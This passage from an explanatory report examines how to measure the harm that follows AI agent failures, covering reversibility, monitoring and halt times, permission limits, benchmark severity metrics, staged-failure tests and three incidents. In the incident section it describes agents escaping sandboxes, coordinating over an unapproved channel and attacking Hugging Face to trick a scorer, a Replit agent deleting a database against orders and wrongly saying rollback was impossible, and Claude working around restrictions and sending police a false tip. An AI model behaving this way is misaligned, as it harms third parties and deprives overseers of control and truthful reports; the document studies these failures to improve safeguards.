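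It is easy to misclassify an action as reversible, because software may offer an undo command that doesn't restore what people have lost. Deleting a message removes it from the screen, but the recipient may already have read it. If an agent leaks a password, the owner can change it, but a customer can't easily change a leaked home address.

An agent's error can do harm even when the database is successfully restored. Suppose the company makes a backup at 2 a.m., the agent erases the database at 4 p.m., and staff have it working again by 7 p.m. The erasure counts as reversible, but the company has lost 14 hours of orders and three hours of service. Hourly snapshots would limit the lost orders to an hour's worth at most, but they wouldn't shorten the outage. If the company records only whether its backups worked, it will miss both losses.

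Anthropic has the best data on how often deployed agents take irreversible actions. It sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or sending a message) from agents that customers had built on its models. Claude classified 0.8% of them, about 8,000, as irreversible. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified involvement where there was none.

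Even at a rate of 0.8%, a task with 200 tool calls would have an 80% chance of including at least one irreversible action if such actions were spread evenly (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰). They are probably concentrated in certain jobs. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents make many small edits and programmers keep old versions. By contrast, an agent that answers customers' emails takes an irreversible action every time it sends a reply.

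Claude classified each call from its context but could not see the whole system around it, so it could not always tell whether a person would review the result later. Some calls came from tests and had no real effects. The data cover only late 2025 and early 2026, and companies may have given agents more consequential work since then.

### How soon someone notices and stops it

The time to halt an agent is the time it takes to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent, and make it stop. OpenAI has published figures for all three steps, though they apply to its research systems and come from different months.

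OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't.

The last part is much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. A job needs permission for each request for more output, and Control Room makes the next request fail. Halting can take up to 35 seconds because the servers temporarily store earlier permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests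 by default.

For the refund agent, most of the loss would occur before anyone tries to stop it. Without a daily cap, the agent can lose $1,000 a minute, so half an hour to raise an alert and another half-hour to decide would allow a loss of $60,000. Halving the time to raise an alert would save $15,000. The final 35 seconds needed to stop the agent would add less than $600, so making the stop instant would save only about 1% of the total.

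Companies can also save time by letting software make the decision. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's monitoring can pause a job when the risk is high enough. But in a September incident, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an alert came within 15 minutes, the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026).

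Stopping a model doesn't undo its earlier actions. If a refund agent has scheduled a hundred payments for midnight, stopping it at 11 p.m. won't cancel them. The company should therefore measure the time until the last harmful effect, which may come after the model stops.

Srivastava expresses the chance of containing a failure as a product of three probabilities:

P(contained) = d × t × c

The probability of containing a failure is d × t × c, where d is the probability that monitoring detects the failure, t is the probability that someone then intervenes in time, and c is the probability that the intervention contains the failure. In an invented example, the most favourable values are 90%, 80% and 80%. Their product is 57.6%, so even in the best case 42.4% of failures are not contained. If nobody intervenes in time, a monitor that detects every failure still prevents no harm.

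The share of harm prevented may differ from the share of failures contained. If a monitor mostly catches failures that would have been harmless, containing 57.6% of failures will prevent less than 57.6% of the harm. A monitor for the refund agent should therefore prioritize unusual payments and disclosures over badly formatted replies.

### What the limits cost in lost work

A company could make an agent nearly harmless by giving it no access to anything, as Patil and colleagues note, but it would also be nearly useless. Tests of permission systems therefore need to report how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes as well as how many attacks succeed. *AGENTCAP*'s evaluation uses 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 cases in which an attacker interferes. *MetaPermit* (2026) also measures the share of cases in which the agent finishes the user's task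 and the attack fails.

*APPA* (2026) illustrates the trade-off. It tests a system that restricts what an agent can do with information from untrusted sources and helps the agent find a permitted way to continue when a rule blocks an action.

| | With the restrictions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0 of 720 | 30.0% to 39.5% |
| Tasks completed | 64.2% to 76.7% | 90.0% to 92.5% |

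The ranges cover different models and prompts. The restrictions stopped every attack but reduced the task completion rate by 13 to 28 percentage points. An attacker who knew the rules might do better.

The drawback of the restrictions looks much smaller on the combined measure. Without restrictions, at least 30% of attacks succeeded, so if both rates cover the same runs, the agent completed the task and defeated the attack in at most 70% of them. With restrictions, no attack succeeded, so every completed task counts, and the result is 64.2% to 76.7%. But this comparison applies when every session is under attack. Most customers who write to the refund agent just want a refund, so the company would face the drawback in nearly every session and benefit from the restrictions in few.

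Suppose attackers target one session in 100, and restrictions lower their success rate from 35% to zero but also lower the agent's task completion rate by 20 percentage points. Over 100 sessions of one task each, the restrictions prevent an average of 0.35 successful attacks and lose 20 tasks. They are worth having if a successful attack does more than 57 times as much harm as a lost task. If an employee can finish a lost task for $5, the break-even point is a loss of about $286 per successful attack. It would be lower if the restrictions also prevented some of the agent's own mistakes.

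How much usefulness an agent loses to security restrictions depends heavily on the design. *APPA* also tested agents on long office tasks. When its developers removed the plans that help a blocked agent recover, one agent's completion rate fell to 35.0%. No attack succeeded with or without the plans, so they made the system more useful without making it less secure.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) proposes mandatory access control, in which agents have to follow security rules that they can't change. Its system completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. A rival system, IsolateGPT, reduced task success by up to 34% and wrongly flagged up to 20% of legitimate cases in tasks that needed several tools. This comparison comes from the same paper, so an independent test might find a smaller gap, but the results suggest that stricter permissions don't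 always make an agent much less useful.

Monitoring and isolation also take computing power, money and time. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also said that securing its research environments had caused great expense and delay, and that many jobs involving its Astra models were still on hold while engineers moved them to the new environments.

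For the refund agent, the drawbacks of a cap depend mostly on its size. Suppose the shop receives 30 valid claims a day, averaging $40 each, or $1,200 in total. A $500 daily cap lets the agent pay about 12 of them and leaves 18 for employees. At five minutes each, those take employees an hour and a half every day. A dishonest customer could also use up the cap early and delay everyone else's refunds.

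A $1,500 cap would let the agent handle every claim on a normal day and still lower the maximum loss in the 10-minute fault from $10,000 to $1,500. A $500 cap would save at most another $1,000 when the fault occurs, but would require the extra hour and a half of work each day. Unless such faults are common, the shop would do better with the $1,500 cap.

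## How to test the harm that follows a failure

A spending cap limits losses only if the payment server enforces it, and a backup helps only if staff can restore it. To measure the damage a failure does in practice, evaluators can wait for an agent to fail and grade what happened, or they can cause the failure themselves, as crash-test laboratories do with cars.

### Grading failures as they occur

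*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, uses the waiting method. It tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

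Each model attempted each task five times to show how consistently it behaves. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.36 for one that succeeds in four runs out of five. Other metrics measure how well an agent handles disruptions and whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded.

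Safety has its own two metrics, which Rabanser and colleagues keep out of the overall average. An AI grader, GPT-4o, reads the record of each run and checks it against rules such as verifying the customer's identity and refunding the right amount. It also rates how serious each error was. Then

compliance = share of runs without a violation

harm score = 1 − mean severity weight of the runs with a violation

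Each run with a violation takes the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The mean of these weights leaves out runs without a violation, so it estimates harm given a failure separately from the failure rate.

The most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The table uses τ-bench results from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching web pages for Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The last column is the product of the two before it.

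| Model | Released | Runs solved | Runs with a violation | Mean severity weight | Expected severity per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 64.1% | 0.70 | 0.449 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 42.3% | 33.1% | 0.58 | 0.192 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 5.1% | 0.63 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 6.4% | 0.60 | 0.038 |

GPT-5.5 broke rules a tenth as often as Claude 3 Haiku, but its violations were only slightly less severe on average. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from avoiding failures.

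Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most violations are low to moderate in severity. The scores for an earlier group of 13 agents in Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* are less reassuring. The mean weights range from 0.50 to 0.75, so the worst violation in a run was at least moderate on average. Both findings can be true, because a run may contain several minor violations and one serious one.

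In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues argue that these metrics are not redundant, because a capable model is certain to be reliable only if its accuracy is perfect. Today's models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same score can fail in very different ways. In one example, they imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. The first sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the second has permanently deleted shared documents. They don't establish how much real models of equal accuracy differ in the severity of their failures.

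### Why failures can look worse as a model improves

Suppose an old model and a new one attempt the same 100 tasks. The old model fails 20. The new model fails 5 of those 20 and no others, and does the same damage on each as the old model did.

| | Failures of severity 0.25 | Failures of severity 1.0 | Mean severity | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 16 | 4 | 0.40 | 8.0 |
| New model | 2 | 3 | 0.70 | 3.5 |

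The new model does less than half as much total harm as the old one and does no worse on any task. But the mean severity of its failures rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and its harm score on the Princeton formula drops from 0.60 to 0.30. This happens because the new model avoids 14 of the 16 minor failures but only 1 of the 4 serious ones, so serious failures make up a larger share of those that remain.

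This is a selection effect, and it can also make a model look better than it is. If the new model had avoided all four serious failures but none of the minor ones, mean severity would have fallen to 0.25, even though nobody had done anything to limit the damage from a failure.

Evaluators can check for the effect by comparing the models only on the tasks that both fail. In this example, mean severity on those five tasks is 0.70 for both models. But that comparison discards most of the old model's failures, and fewer tasks remain the better the new model is.

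Another way is to separate the kinds of failure from the damage each kind does:

harm given a failure = Σ (share of failures of type k) × (average damage from type k)

The sum covers all types of failure. The shares depend mostly on the model's judgment, since they describe which mistakes it still makes. The damage from each type depends mostly on permissions, reach and reversibility. In the example, a minor failure causes 0.25 damage and a serious one causes 1.0, whichever model makes it. If an evaluator applies the old model's shares (80% minor and 20% serious) to both models, both score 0.40. Statisticians use the same method when they compare death rates in two countries as if both had the same mix of ages.

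The Princeton averages don't include this adjustment. The small drop in severity between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 could therefore hide a larger change in either direction.

### Few violations and an AI grader

GPT-5.5's violation rate of 6.4% corresponds to 5 runs out of 78. That total implies three runs for each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five per task. If the grader had rated one of the five violating runs high instead of medium, the mean weight would have risen from 0.60 to 0.70, the same as Claude 3 Haiku's. The five runs also may not be independent, because an agent that repeats a task can repeat its mistake.

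More runs would help, but GPT-5.5 would need about 1,560 of them to produce 100 with a violation. The safest of the 13 earlier agents had a compliance rate of 99%, or one violating run out of 130, so its harm score is based on that run alone.

An agent with no violations has no severity to average, yet three agents in Princeton's *Safety on GAIA* have a harm score of 1.00. The lowest severity weight is 0.25, so no agent with a violation can score above 0.75, and the grader presumably found no violations for these three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* combines GAIA with τ-bench and gives one agent a harm score of 0.88, which is possible only if the agent was scored as having no violations on at least one of the two benchmarks. A reader could easily take the 0.88 as evidence that the agent's failures are mild.

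The grader, GPT-4o, adds its own errors. It reads a transcript and estimates how serious an error was, including what could have happened as a result, but doesn't measure actual loss. Its instructions define a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example. Rabanser and colleagues then convert scores in that range to medium, with a weight of 0.5. They also convert scores of 3.5 to 5.5, which the instructions define as medium, to low. This conversion is part of the reason the violations appear mild. Under these weights, the worst possible violation counts only four times as much as a trivial one.

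Grading errors distort the results more for a safe model than for an unsafe one. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless runs as low-severity violations. GPT-5.5 has 73 harmless runs, so it would gain about two false violations, and its mean weight would fall from 0.60 to 0.50. Claude 3 Haiku has only 28 harmless runs, so it would gain about one, and its mean would barely change.

Faulty tasks cause a similar problem. The lowest compliance rate among the 13 agents is 59% in Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*, which includes the 24 flawed tasks, compared with 67% on the verified tasks.

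Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that AI grading has reliability problems and plan to work on measures that humans have checked or that need no AI grader. τ-bench already has the data to measure the harm from some violations without an AI grader. An agent's success is judged by comparing the final state of the airline's database with the correct one, and an evaluator could use the same comparison to calculate how many dollars went to the wrong person.

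### Causing the failure on purpose

In a staged-failure test, a script takes the place of the model. Evaluators copy the deployed system, including its permissions, limits, backups and staff procedures. The script sends the copy bad actions from a fixed list, one at a time, using the same tools and login credentials the model would use. After each action, the evaluators record whether it went through, what it affected, how long it took someone to notice, and what was still lost after recovery. They reset the copy before the next action.

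In a hypothetical test of the shop's refund agent, the controls are a $100 limit on each refund, a daily cap of $1,500 and a nightly backup.

| Scripted action | Damage without the controls | Damage with the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $4,000 for a $40 kettle | $4,000 | $0 |
| Issue 200 mistaken refunds of $50 | $10,000 | $1,500 |
| Delete the customer database | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Email the customer list to a stranger | 20,000 addresses | 20,000 addresses |

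The actions are the same in both columns, so the differences in damage come from the controls. The last row shows a gap in those controls, none of which limits what the agent can send by email.

The test avoids the selection effect because the evaluators choose the failures. It also doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so the script would produce the same table if the shop switched to a more capable model and changed nothing else. The evaluators can count dollars and records without asking an AI to rate them, and they can repeat an action hundreds of times in an afternoon.

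To draw conclusions from such a test, Srivastava has the evaluators first decide what failure rate they would accept. In the invented refund example, they want to show that fewer than 10% of forced over-limit refunds go through. None of the first 25 attempts succeeds, but the true rate could still be as high as 13.7%, so the result counts as unresolved. An independent reviewer then runs 60 more attempts, which are enough to meet the threshold for a restricted pilot.

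Running the test with a control on and off shows how much the control reduces harm. In another invented example, harm follows 12 of 40 forced failures with the control off and 1 of 80 with it on. The raw rates suggest that the control prevents 96% of the harmful outcomes. Srivastava instead compares the highest plausible rate with the control on to the lowest plausible rate with it off, which supports a reduction of only 59%.

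Controls that rely on people are harder to test, because employees who know about a drill will pay closer attention. Srivastava therefore proposes planting known errors among ordinary work, at the normal volume. The evaluators record how many errors the reviewers catch, how many correct actions they reject, and how long they spend on each item. If reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds, they probably aren't reading it. Evaluators also need enough drills, because staff who step in on time in all 10 drills could still have a true success rate as low as 69%.

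### What published fault-injection studies do

Engineers have long tested computer systems with fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault to see how the system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) applies this method to groups of communicating agents and explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

Studies of agents usually insert a fault into the agent's inputs and then grade its response. In robustness tests by Rabanser and colleagues, 20% of tool calls met a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the responses that tools return, testing five agent setups on 12 types of fault with ten cases of each type. The agents passed an average of 93 of the 120 cases. Their average scores were 8.6 to 10 out of 10 for failed tool calls, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for faults in data quality.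 These results are useful because an agent that trusts bad data may go on to issue a mistaken refund, but they measure avoidance, since they depend on how well the agent handles the fault.

An evaluator who records only the result of a test can't tell whether the agent ignored the evidence or had none. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same result even though the agent saw the correct information in one and had no access to it in the other. Similarly, an employee who fails to stop a scripted refund may never have had the alert on their screen.

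*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closer to a crash test by damaging the model and leaving everything around it intact. For each faulty run, the researchers picked one of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and flipped two bits in it. They ran 218 tasks repeatedly with and without such faults, for 6,814 runs in total. This method causes failures instead of waiting for them, but the researchers can't choose which bad actions the damaged model will take. So if one system suffers more harm than another, the cause may be weaker limits or worse actions by its model.

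*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) applies fault injection to the actions agents take through tools. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If a refund command is idempotent, an agent that repeats it after a timeout won't pay the customer twice. But idempotency doesn't bring the money back if the refund was wrong. A staged test should therefore include both a repeated command and a wrong one.

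Srivastava's specification is closer to a test of harm than any of these, because it forces the bad action and checks whether harm follows. But nobody has yet tried it on a real system.

### What a script leaves out

A script stops when the server rejects its command, but an agent may try something else. After the server refuses a $4,000 refund, an agent might send fifteen refunds of $100 and use up the daily cap. Evaluators can add known workarounds to the script. They can also let a capable model look for new ones, but the result depends on that model's ability, so they would have to repeat the test whenever a better model came out.

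A script can also overstate the damage, because a real agent sometimes notices its own mistake and tells someone, which may prevent hours of undetected loss. A company that relies on the agent to do this has to test the agent as well as the controls.

Choosing which actions to stage is a larger problem. A company that writes its own list may choose failures that its controls already stop, and any list will omit failures that nobody has imagined. Recorded failures would make a better starting point. The 13 earlier agents in the Princeton results had well over a hundred runs with violations on τ-bench. Evaluators could extract the bad actions from records like these, replay them in every system they want to compare, and measure how much damage each one does.

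Neither the script nor the replay shows how often failures will happen in use. To estimate the average harm per failure, evaluators still have to weight each action by its share of real failures. Most of the harm from a dangerous answer, such as a phishing email, happens outside the system, so evaluators can't stage it.

### Whether the results apply beyond the test

Stanovsky and colleagues object that AI tests, unlike crash tests, have no theory for extending their results to new conditions. They took 160 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, AIRBench, and wrote 20 versions of each, changing the formatting and surrounding instructions but keeping the harmful content. They tested these on 11 models with up to 70 billion parameters, collecting 35,200 responses. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20%. In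 some cases, changing a few characters made a model give dangerous instructions instead of refusing. The models were fairly small, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the responses, so some of the variation may come from the grading. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a model will behave in use as it did on one version of a test.

The objection is much weaker when ordinary software enforces the limit. A server that rejects refunds above $100 compares the requested amount with that limit. If it rejects $101, its code gives a reason to expect that it will also reject $4,000, and an engineer can read that code. The wording of the customer's email makes no difference because the check doesn't use it.

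Software can still fail in ways that a single test won't reveal. A check may cover refunds but not gift cards, or treat 100 euros as 100 dollars. A server may approve two simultaneous refunds that together exceed a daily cap because it hasn't yet recorded either. Restoring a backup may take minutes on a small test copy but hours on the full database. Engineers can look for these problems by reading the code and testing unusual cases, but nobody can read a model's weights to find out which wording will make it fail.

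Test results for other controls carry over only to similar conditions. A language model that monitors the agent may catch a suspicious action in one format and miss it in another, as the models in Stanovsky and colleagues' experiment did with harmful requests. An employee's attention also varies with workload and how the request looks.

The objection also applies fully to the mix of failures. No theory predicts which bad actions a new model will take, so the shares in the weighted sum may change with every upgrade even if the damage from each action stays the same. In Srivastava's example, a major change of model invalidates the earlier evidence about over-limit refunds, even though the check that stops them runs outside the model. The company would learn little from repeating the same 60 commands, since the server should handle them the same way. The new tests should focus on commands that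 the old model never tried.

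## Three incidents read on both dimensions

Evaluators choose the failures in a staged test, while real incidents show how well an agent's limits work when its operators aren't expecting trouble. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's database. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip, and OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The same questions apply to each case: what failed, what the agent could access, what stopped the damage, how long detection took, what could be undone, and which dimension most needed a better score.

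Three chosen cases can't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the similar runs in which nothing went wrong. They can't give an average severity either, because incidents usually become public when a victim complains or a company discloses them, and many mild or unnoticed failures are never reported.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit lets people build apps by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been working with the agent for nine days when it deleted his database of executive contacts, according to a Spanish blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

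The agent had access to the live production database rather than a test copy. No software enforced Lemkin's order, so it protected the database only as long as the agent complied.

The agent later wrote that it understood Lemkin's rule and had made "a catastrophic error in judgment", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. This is weak evidence that the agent knowingly broke the rule, because a language model can produce a plausible confession whatever the real cause was. The agent was also wrong about something much easier to check. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post reproduced by LatestLY.

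Lemkin posted about both the deletion and the recovery on July 18, so he seems to have got the data back soon after discovering the loss. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which may simply mean that Lemkin started the rollback himself.

Replit had designed the rollback before the incident, and The Stack points out that the company's quick-start guide already said it covers database changes. The rollback returns the app to a checkpoint and discards everything after it, so even a successful one can lose recent work. It also helps only if someone uses it. Vanlightly considers it lucky that Lemkin went against the agent's advice, and a more trusting user might have given up on the data. Users should get information about recovery from the software that keeps the backups, since the agent that caused the loss may also be wrong about whether the data can be recovered.

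Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Fortune reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. With the databases separated, an agent that issued the same command while working on the development version would delete only test data.

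A more obedient agent would also have left the contacts intact, but Lemkin had already tried relying on the agent to obey him. Reducing the harm given a failure would have helped him most, because separate databases also protect against mistakes that no instruction anticipates.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment from Anthropic to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Claude filled out a form to say it might have information about a murder listed there, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

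The police learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, so no detective had spent time on it.

Detection and reporting together took 81 days. The spam label may have contributed to the delay, because it kept the tip away from the people most likely to notice a problem and complain. The harm stayed small, but anyone outside Anthropic was also unlikely to discover the failure.

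Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after notifying the police. *Investigating unintended model actions* sorts the incidents into four groups, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". That fairly describes what happened in Philadelphia, but the company had little to do with the outcome. Claude had access to the live web, no software at Anthropic blocked the submission, and the spam screening belonged to the police website.

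Nobody can unsend a tip, but the police can delete one they haven't acted on. If a detective had followed up this tip, the detective would have wasted hours and might have questioned someone about a murder because of a practice exercise. The police responded that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

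The Associated Press reports that Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The training change is meant to prevent failures, while cutting web access limits how far a failure can reach.

The training may help less with this kind of failure than with the others. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. But the tip form accepted Claude's submission, so there may have been no restriction to work around. Claude needed to recognise that a murder investigation was the wrong place for an example task. Without live web access, the tip could not have reached the police, whether or not Claude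 recognised this.

A better score on either dimension would have made little difference to the damage that occurred, but limiting harm would have done the most to reduce the damage that could have occurred. Anthropic could have blocked form submissions or used copies of the websites, since testing whether a model can fill out a form doesn't require sending it to the police.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

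The third incident caused far more damage. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep them offline, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unapproved channel between July 7 and 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only that week, so the counts exclude any earlier or later activity.

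The 58% that comes from dividing 700 by 1,200 is not the model's failure rate, because the agents influenced one another, as they did in Vaid's experiments on cheating in teams. An evaluator could also count the whole attack as one failure, which would make the number of failures much smaller and the harm per failure much larger.

Most of the agents that joined wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer. Their written reasoning shows that some saw a problem with this. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but returned to the goal of finding a solution, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The failure was therefore partly one of propensity.

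Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models or datasets on its platform. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The damage also extended to other companies. OpenAI (2026) reported in updates to its first disclosure that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

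Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems. Its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff then closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. The company announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI took longer to detect the activity. Its monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. From July 13 until the alert, the agents attacked OpenAI's internal networks, and they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Earlier detection might have prevented them from gaining that access. Customer data and products were unaffected.

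OpenAI had also missed a much earlier warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and accessing the internet when they weren't supposed to. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't realise how significant the May sighting was. OpenAI recognised the problem more than seven weeks after that first sighting. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the guardrails it used for public products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe.

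One safeguard hindered Hugging Face's efforts to limit the harm from the attack. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and used it to examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

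Replacing credentials and rebuilding servers undid part of the damage. The exposure of the private data was irreversible because nobody can ensure that every copy is gone.

Which dimension would have helped most depends on which event counts as the failure. If it is the attack on Hugging Face, avoidance would have helped most, because the isolation had already failed by then and agents that refused to attack another company would have done it no harm. If the failure is the unauthorised internet access in May, the attack is part of the harm that followed, and a quicker response would have helped most. Forlini quotes OpenAI as accepting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

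OpenAI has since worked on both dimensions. To avoid more failures, it accelerated its alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, and set stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development. To limit harm, it deactivated the research model, isolated its sandboxes more strictly, and put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning. It also centralised its incident response and, later in the year, introduced its internet restrictions and 35-second halt.

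### Luck and designed limits

Something kept the harm down in all three cases, but the company whose agent failed had provided it in only one.

| Incident | What limited the harm | Who provided it | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Rollback | Replit | Lemkin ignoring the agent's advice |
| Philadelphia | Spam screening | The police tip website | The screening catching this tip |
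| Hugging Face | Detection and containment | Hugging Face | The victim having strong security |

Somebody designed each of these safeguards, but Anthropic and OpenAI were still lucky, because neither had arranged for the safeguard that protected its victim and neither could count on the next victim having one. Forlini raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or hospital, where the consequences could be more serious.

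A single good outcome is weak evidence of how much harm to expect next time. Suppose a police website's spam screening catches 80% of false tips, and each one it misses wastes 10 hours of detectives' time. The expected loss is 2 hours per tip, even though four out of five tips waste no time. A company that sent one tip and saw no harm would have little basis for concluding that the risk was negligible, because one caught tip is consistent, at 95% confidence, with screening that catches as few as 5% of them. Anthropic could test a block on its own servers thousands of times, but it couldn't test the police website's screening without sending the police more false tips.

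The cases also show the difference between an instruction and a permission limit, which a company can check by asking what would happen if the agent ignored the rule. When the agent ignored Lemkin's instruction, it deleted a database. If it had lacked permission to delete records, the same command would have produced an error message.

OpenAI's isolation was a real permission limit because it didn't rely on the agents' obedience. The agents still found ways around it, and such workarounds will be harder to rule out as models become more capable. A limit therefore needs to be tested against the agent it is meant to restrain.

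An incident can also cause far less damage than the agent's access allowed. Most of the agents at Hugging Face were looking for information about a test. With a different goal, they could have used the same access to do far more damage. An incident report should therefore record what the agent could have affected as well as what it damaged. In the Replit incident, the agent could have affected the whole contact database, but the lasting loss was at most the work done since the last checkpoint.

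## Whether harm given a failure is independent of capability

A server that rejects refunds above $100 does so whether the model requesting them is weak or strong. If every limit worked like this, a company could measure the harm from its agent's failures once and reuse the result after every upgrade. The measurement also wouldn't rise with general capability, as scores on many safety benchmarks do even without any work on safety.

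The argument that harm given a failure doesn't depend on capability has three premises:

1. A limit enforced outside the model works the same way whichever model is running.
2. The damage from a failure depends only on the limits.
3. The limits stay the same when the model changes.

An evaluator could draw a strong or a weak conclusion from these premises. Let D(m, L) be the average damage from a failure by model m under limits L, and let C(L) be the most damage those limits allow. The strong conclusion is that D(m, L) is the same for every model. The weak one is that D(m, L) ≤ C(L) for every model, so the average can vary between models but can't exceed a fixed ceiling. The weak conclusion is easier to defend because it doesn't need the second premise.

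### More damage with the same permissions

Suppose the shop's server caps refunds at $1,500 a day, and an attacker plants an instruction telling the agent to send refunds to the attacker's account. A weak agent issues three refunds of $50 before it loses track of the order numbers. A stronger one works through the orders until it reaches the cap. The same limit holds in both cases, but the stronger agent does ten times as much damage.

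How much an agent's capability adds to the harm from a failure depends on what the agent is permitted to do. If it can only refund up to $100 on the current order, capability adds little. If it has open-ended permissions, such as running code or emailing customers, the damage depends on what the model can do with them. Customers will ignore a garbled email from a confused agent, but thousands of them may follow a well-written one that contains a wrong instruction. With open-ended permissions, the harm from a failure can therefore grow with capability, as the harm from complying with a dangerous request does.

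Anthropic makes a similar point in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A more capable model can cause greater harm when it acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding of a request, especially if it is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

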